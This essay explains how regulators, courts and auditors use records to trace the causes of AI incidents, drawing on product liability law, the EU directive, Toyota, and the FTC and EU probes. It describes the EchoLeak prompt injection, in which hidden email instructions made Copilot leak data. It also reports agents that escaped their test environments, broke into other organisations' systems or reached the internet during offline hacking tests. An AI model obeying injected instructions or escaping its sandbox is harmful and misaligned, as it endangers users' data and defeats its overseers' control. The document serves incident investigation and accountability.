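Companies seldom publish their designers' notes or server logs, but regulators, courts and auditors whose contracts allow it can obtain them, along with internal messages, approvals of changes and the results of pre-launch experiments. People often wrote these records before they had any reason to defend the decision, which makes the records much better evidence of intention than the system's behavior.

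In the kidney-bean example, a thousand more refusals couldn't show whether the company's lawyers foresaw that the chatbot would turn away cooks. A message warning them about this before the launch would be strong evidence that they did. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the lawyers foresaw the problem. The investigator has a 50% chance of finding such a message if they did and a 2% chance if they didn't, perhaps because they never opened it. Finding the message raises the probability that they foresaw the problem to 96%, while finding nothing lowers it only to about 34%, because people also discuss problems in person and delete messages.

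| Record | What it can establish | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a change | Who allowed it, when, and for what stated purpose | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Experiment results | Whether the company had measured the effect before launch | Whether the decision-makers read them |
| Internal messages | Who knew of a problem and how they responded | Conversations in person |
| Full logs | What the system received and did at each step | Anyone's purpose |

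Investigators with subpoena power can also question people under oath. This helps when an approval was recorded without a reason, or when the files don't show whether an executive read a warning.

### A framework for incidents involving agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the records an investigator needs to test each possible cause of an incident. It draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace the causes of an accident from an organization's practices down to one person's mistake.

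System factors are problems in how the developer built the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They can arise from training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, or the harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors come last in the chain and are the agent's own visible mistakes.

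Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into four types, which they illustrate with a coding agent adding payments to a website. The agent might overlook part of the existing code (observation) or fail to realize that subscriptions require repeated billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision-making) or leave out the code that handles errors (action execution). These labels describe behavior and don't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

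| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and harness logs | Yes | – | – |
| User's prompts and outside information | – | Yes | – |
| Model's reasoning, answers and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | – | – |
| Tool versions, permissions and errors | – | Yes | – |

Investigators may also need to rerun the incident, which requires the exact model version, its settings and access to the system.

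The main worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

The system factor was that Copilot's defenses did not catch the incoming instructions or stop the outgoing data. The contextual factor was the attacker's email, in an inbox Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Public advisories omit the details that would settle this, so Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator should ask for: logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and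 the outputs, the model's reasoning, and the change logs for Copilot's defenses and the later fix.

Those records could also show which of the three causes was at work. If the logs showed that a filter had crashed and let the email through unchecked, contrary to its design, the cause would be an infrastructure bug. If the filter had worked as designed and the model had obeyed the email anyway, learned behavior would be a better explanation. A change log might instead show that someone had loosened the filter to reduce false alarms. That would be a deliberate policy, and the messages about it might reveal whether anyone foresaw the risk. (These are hypothetical findings, and nothing public shows that any of them is what happened at Microsoft.)

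The framework doesn't by itself separate policy, learned behavior and bugs. An instruction that an executive approved, a habit from training and a broken piece of the harness all count as system factors. An investigator who stops at "system factor" knows which records to read next, but not whether anyone chose the behavior.

Public databases of AI incidents have a similar weakness because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. One database attributed offensive remarks by Luda, a Korean chatbot, to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues point out that more information could identify the cause more precisely, for example by showing whether the instructions given to the people who rated answers had biased their feedback. That would matter a great deal for assigning blame, because someone at a company writes those instructions.

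### How long the records last

An investigator can't obtain logs that a company has already deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept organizations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers can arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing by default.

Thirty days is short compared with some of the incidents in earlier sections. Claude Code's caching bug began on March 26, 2026, and Anthropic published its postmortem on April 23. Under a 30-day limit, the first affected conversations would have expired on April 25. The unaffected ones from early March, which an investigator would need for comparison, would already have been deleted. Ben Vanik could study that period because Claude Code had saved transcripts on his computer.

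Keeping all records forever would solve this problem but reduce users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep records for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation, with a longer period for agents used in riskier settings, such as helping people make financial decisions. They also want companies to keep a change log for every model version, covering its training data, feedback and harness. A change log contains little personal information, so companies have less reason to delete it, and it is often more useful than saved conversations for finding out who decided what.

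A request from outsiders can lead a company to find incidents that its own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases where Claude had reached the internet during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Because the scan relied on AI agents to search, it missed some transcripts from tests that had also been online. Staff noticed the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, only while assembling material requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

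### How product liability law divides the causes

Courts faced similar questions about cars and appliances long before chatbots existed. American law varies by state, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, describes three kinds of defect, any of which could occur in an oven controlled by an AI model.

| Defect | What makes the product defective | Example |
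|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | It departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care | A faulty chip corrupts the software in one oven |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The model in every oven mistakes smoke for steam |
| Failure to warn | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | The manual doesn't mention that the model can't recognize plastic |

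The legal categories of design defect and manufacturing defect only partly match the distinction between policy, learned behavior and bugs. Leaving an automatic shutoff out of an AI-controlled oven to save money is a policy, and misclassifying smoke as steam is a learned behavior. An injured person would probably argue that each is a design defect. An infrastructure bug that affects one oven is a manufacturing defect. If every oven has the same bad code, lawyers can argue for either category, because each oven matches the code the company shipped but not the specification its engineers wrote.

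This argument is harder to make about a language model. If the model's intended design is a published document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a learned behavior that violates the document departs from the design, and the developer could be liable however careful it was. If the design is the training process and the weights it produced, the model is as designed, and the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The second reading seems more natural to me, because every copy of the model shares the behavior, but it leaves someone who has never seen the training records with much more to prove.

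Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

None of the three categories requires proof that the company meant to hurt anyone. What the company knew still matters, especially for a failure to warn, because it affects which risks were foreseeable. Evidence that executives knew of a danger and ignored it can also lead to punitive damages.

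### When nobody has to find the cause

Under the Restatement, a jury can sometimes infer a defect from the malfunction itself. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. Suppose the new oven turns itself on at 3 a.m. and starts a fire while its owner is away. Her lawyer may not know whether the model, the code or the wiring was at fault. If the evidence rules out a power surge and tampering, a jury can still conclude that the oven was defective when she bought it.

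This rule is harder to apply to a chatbot because the user's wording affects every answer, sampling adds chance, and a bad answer isn't as plainly abnormal as an oven that turns itself on. Even when the rule lets a jury infer a defect and decide who should pay, it doesn't identify what an engineer would need to repair.

In other areas of law, a case can be decided without establishing why the AI misbehaved. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him because the airline was responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal didn't need to know whether the chatbot had invented the rule, read an old page or followed a bad instruction.

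### The EU's new rules on evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was at fault. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update.

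The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but it excludes property and data that people use for work. Someone who only lost time because a coding assistant got worse would have no claim under it.

The directive's disclosure rule could matter more to outsiders than its definition of a defect. Once an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a developer could not just hand over millions of lines of raw logs.

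The directive also tells courts when to presume what the injured person would otherwise have to prove.

| When this happens | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction causes the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect |
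| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is too difficult to prove |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The owner of the oven could rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions. If that didn't apply, she could ask for the oven's logs and the company's test results. If the company refused, she would gain a presumption in her favor. If it complied but even experts couldn't trace the cause of the fire, she could rely on the presumption in the last row by showing that a defect was likely.

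If a company refuses to disclose its training records, the court presumes a defect whatever the reason for the refusal. The records might contain proof of a bad decision, or the company might value its secrets more than winning the case. Investigators therefore shouldn't treat the presumption as a finding about what happened, and someone compiling statistics on AI failures would be wrong to record the case as a confirmed bug.

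It is also unclear how far the directive covers bad advice from chatbots, because it says that information is not itself a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled under the older directive that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the newspaper column, while an injured user could reply that the software producing the answer is itself defective.

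### Toyota's unintended acceleration

The dispute over Toyota's cars shows that even investigators with official access can miss things. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Some drivers and safety advocates suspected that the electronic throttle was also to blame, so the US highway safety regulator asked NASA to examine it.

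In February 2011 NASA's engineers reported that they had found no electronic flaw that could cause the large, dangerous throttle openings drivers described. They also cautioned that the system was too complex to prove that none existed. The regulator believed that the two mechanical problems were the only known causes, and that many of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard a different assessment. Jean Bookout had been driving a 2005 Camry when it sped out of control and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's source code in a secure room. He testified that a small memory corruption could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that some safety checks depended on the same task. According to Barr, NASA had wrongly believed the memory had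 hardware protection against such errors, and had not seen the code for a second chip that monitored the main one.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in damages. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

The two assessments conflict less than they appear to, because NASA did not find a cause and Barr only found a way the software could fail. Experts could produce the failure in test cars by deliberately stopping the task, but no log showed that it had happened in Bookout's car. A civil jury needs only to find a defect more likely than not, a much lower standard than an engineer would want before announcing the cause.

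An AI company that says "independent experts found no fault" should expect questions about what the experts could examine. If a fault is 50% likely before an audit, and the audit has an 80% chance of finding a fault that exists, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault to about 17%. If missing code and wrong information reduce the audit's chance of finding a fault to 20%, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 44%.

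Toyota's internal messages showed what its managers knew about sticking pedals, which neither better access to its code nor a test of the pedals could have revealed. In January 2010, a few days before Toyota recalled the affected cars, an American executive wrote to a colleague that "the time to hide on this one is over." The message showed that people at the company were aware of the problem and had been keeping quiet. In 2014 Toyota admitted to the US Justice Department that it had misled the public about the pedals and floor mats, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. The message concerns a mechanical part and is not evidence about the software.

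### Duties to report incidents

Some AI developers must now report serious incidents to the authorities even without a subpoena. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the deadlines. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The code applies only to companies that sign it, but others must still show that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind it.

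A draft of the code that Ezell and colleagues quote called for companies to report the chain of events and "a root cause analysis". Fifteen days may not be enough to find the root cause. In 2025, Anthropic published its postmortem on three Claude bugs about six weeks after the first misrouted request, so an early report would have described only part of the problem. Regulators should treat the cause named in a first report as provisional and compare it with later versions.

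These duties also leave out most of the misbehavior that users complain about. California's definition of a critical incident includes death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. A chatbot that flatters its users or refuses to discuss a politician would rarely qualify. California also keeps the reports out of its public records, so journalists can't read them.

### The FTC and the European Commission

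In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each company's demand runs to 50 pages. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

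The FTC can act against deceptive practices, so after a safety incident it needs to compare what a company told customers, including in marketing materials, with what the company knew. It doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. If a developer advertised a safeguard that often failed, the claim could be deceptive whether the failures came from a policy, a learned behavior or a bug.

A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

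The European Commission is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic agents that left their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. In October, it sent both companies requests for information, asking for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of December 6, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, and under the AI Act the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

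The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the Commission pursues that theory, it will need records from before the tests. Anthropic's incidents involved a misconfigured test environment, the model's learned behavior, and a deliberate policy of running the model without its usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests. A fair judgment about risk assessment depends largely on what the company considered beforehand, such as whether anyone asked what would happen if the environment wasn't sealed. Planning documents might show that, but transcripts of the model's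 actions can't.

### Access by contract

A company can also voluntarily give outsiders access, under a contract that sets what they may see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The three METR researchers read only the internal version of the company's August report. They tentatively agreed with the claim, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

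However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have security reasons to withhold such examples, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But even a careful reader who saw only the public version would have formed too favorable an opinion of the monitoring.

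Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was checking the text. Readers still had to consider that Anthropic might have vetoed a harsher review.

Later terms reduced that concern. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. It gave up its veto but can still require redactions in defined categories,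 such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Unlike a bank examiner, who has legal authority, METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic, the company it is evaluating. METR can't compel anyone to testify, and it has access only as long as Anthropic is willing to provide it.

The greater access produced a less comfortable result for Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But they thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR disclosed in a companion assessment that Anthropic had redacted most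 of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore know that METR relied on this evidence, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it.
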